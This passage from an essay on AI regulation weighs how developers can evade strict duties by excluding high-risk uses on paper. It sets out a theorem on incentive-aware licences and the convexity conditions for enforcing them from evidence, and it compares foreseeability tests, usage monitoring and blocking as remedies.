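Of the three choices, the one that is worst for the developer is best for society. Paper exclusion is better for society than a strict default that everybody obeys, because at this probability strict duties on office work cost more than they save. But if the probability for the whole model is 0.30, paper exclusion is worth −20 and strict duties are worth 30. Evasion then defeats the strict default in the case a cautious regulator adopted it for. If 60% of such products avoided the strict duties through paper exclusion, the policy's average value would fall to 0.

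None of the three matches the 72.4 that society gets when office work has ordinary duties and sensitive work has strict ones. A developer could create that split by selling two versions, one for general use that blocks high-risk uses and one for employers and banks that complies with the strict duties. If all 40 of the revenue lost through blocking comes from customers who want high-risk uses, the second version recovers it. If compliance for that version costs 30, the developer earns 70 from both versions, the same as from declaring broadly. A version with a known purpose should be cheaper to assess, and if compliance costs 20, the developer earns 80.

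### What can a regulator enforce from evidence?

The choice between these strategies depends on what a regulator can detect, and a regulator usually has to judge a product from the outside. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) look for a rule that keeps every non-compliant provider out of the market and every compliant one in it, when the provider knows its own product but the regulator sees only a sample of the product's behaviour.

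In their model, a provider pays a fee *C* to enter the market and chooses a licence from the regulator's list. The licence π sets how much the provider may earn, up to a cap, according to the evidence *z* that appears in testing. The evidence might be the errors that a model makes on sample cases, and each product has a probability distribution *P* over what the test will show. The rule must satisfy two conditions:

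- If *P* is non-compliant, E_P[π(*z*)] ≤ *C* for every licence on the list, so the provider cannot expect to recover its fee.
- If *P* is compliant, E_P[π(*z*)] > *C* for at least one licence, so the provider has a reason to enter.

Singh and colleagues prove that such a list exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a closed, convex set. *Convex* means any mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant. *Closed* means the set includes its boundary, so a sequence of non-compliant distributions cannot converge to a compliant one.

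A provider can meet a rule by mixing two models that each break it. Suppose a hiring tool must be right more than 70% of the time for both older and younger applicants. One model is right for 90% of older applicants and 60% of younger ones, and a second model has the reverse record, so both break the rule. But if the provider sends each applicant to one of the two at random, the tool is right 75% of the time for each group and passes, although neither model has improved.

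The regulator can't stop this with a cleverer licence. What a mixture can expect to earn from a licence is the average of what its two parts would earn:

E_{λP + (1−λ)Q}[π] = λE_P[π] + (1−λ)E_Q[π]

Here λ is the share of cases that go to the first model, and *P* and *Q* are the distributions of the first and second models. If a licence doesn't recover the fee on average for either model, it doesn't for the mixture either. But the rule counts the mixture as compliant, so the mixture should have a profitable licence. The regulator must either admit non-compliant models or exclude mixtures along with any honest single model that is right 75% of the time for both groups, because the two produce the same evidence. This conflict disappears when the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex, because a linear function can then separate any compliant distribution from all the non-compliant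 ones, and the regulator can turn that function into a licence.

Checklists often fail the condition because a product is non-compliant if it fails any item, and the set of products that fail at least one item is usually not convex. One remedy is to treat every mixture of failures as a failure, but this rejects some good products. Another is to use a simpler measure, such as average accuracy across groups. With a threshold of 70%, however, the first hiring model would pass with an average of 75% despite its poor record with younger applicants.

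Singh and colleagues tested the approach on photographs of birds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so an ordinary model often relied on the background. A second model was trained to rely less on the background. With an entry fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the second model's licence grew to the cap as evidence accumulated, while the ordinary model never recovered its fee.

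The theorem is about behaviour, and Singh and colleagues do not apply it to declared uses. If two companies sell the same software to the same kinds of customer, and only one excludes hiring in its terms, tests of the software produce the same evidence for both. A regulator that bases licences on that evidence alone could not treat the companies differently. To enforce an exclusion, the regulator needs evidence of how customers use the software.

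The theorem gives some practical guidance when applied to records of actual use. Suppose a provider that has excluded high-risk uses breaks the rule if either hiring or credit scoring makes up 5% or more of a product's deployments. A product with 8% hiring and another with 8% credit scoring would both fail. If the company merged them into one product, with half the deployments coming from each, each use would fall to 4% and the product would pass. A 5% limit on all high-risk uses combined closes this loophole, because they still make up 8% of the merged product's deployments.

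A limit of zero fails for a different reason. A product can violate it with a share of high-risk use arbitrarily close to zero, so the set of violating products is not closed. No sample can reliably distinguish a product with almost no high-risk use from one with none, so a rule that shut out every violator would also make entry unprofitable for developers who comply. A regulator therefore cannot enforce a total exclusion of high-risk use in this way unless it allows some tolerance.

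The guarantee also depends on providers knowing their own product and avoiding bets they expect to lose. A company that misjudges its product might not be deterred from entering. The theorem also does not cover mistakes in the evidence, such as those caused by customers who disguise what they are doing.

### Foreseeability, monitoring and blocking

A foreseeability test takes little effort because an inspector can apply it to documents before release. It stops a provider from pretending not to know that people use chatbots for hiring. Used alone, though, it would put nearly every general-purpose system in the high tier, since most of the listed uses are foreseeable for a capable chatbot. It also doesn't cover unlisted uses. The new prohibition on intimate fake images applies foreseeability to only one harm and combines it with a requirement for adequate safeguards, so a provider can tell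 what it has to prevent.

Monitoring checks how systems are actually used. In the developer's example, raising the chance of detection from 10% to 40% cuts the necessary fine from more than 250 to more than 62.5. If 1% of deployments are high-risk, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample might also reveal a use that nobody had listed, so monitoring is the only one of the three remedies that reduces the original uncertainty about uses.

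Monitoring reduces privacy, and business customers may object to a provider reading confidential work. Providers also can't monitor how open-weight models are used. Article 4c required a provider to act on misuse that it detected, which gave it a reason not to look for misuse. A regulator could instead require providers to sample use regularly and penalise them for failing to sample or to act on the results, but not for every customer who breaks the terms.

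Blocking is the surest protection where a use is plainly dangerous and easy to recognise. In 2022 Bitkom accepted a limited version, in which an authority could require a provider to cut off a particular user if this was technically possible. Cutting off users only after monitoring has found a problem avoids refusing thousands of ordinary requests to stop a few. Blocking lawful uses such as hiring loses benefits that strict duties would preserve, which amount to 5.2 units in the example of office and sensitive work.

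Bitkom also proposed letting a provider exclude high-risk uses in general but permit a specific one for a named customer. The customer would accept the strict duties in writing, and the provider would have to supply the information needed to meet them. This would let a bank use a general-purpose model for credit scoring under the high tier's rules while office workers used the same model under ordinary ones. It would work only if the provider checked for customers who put the model to high-risk uses without asking permission.
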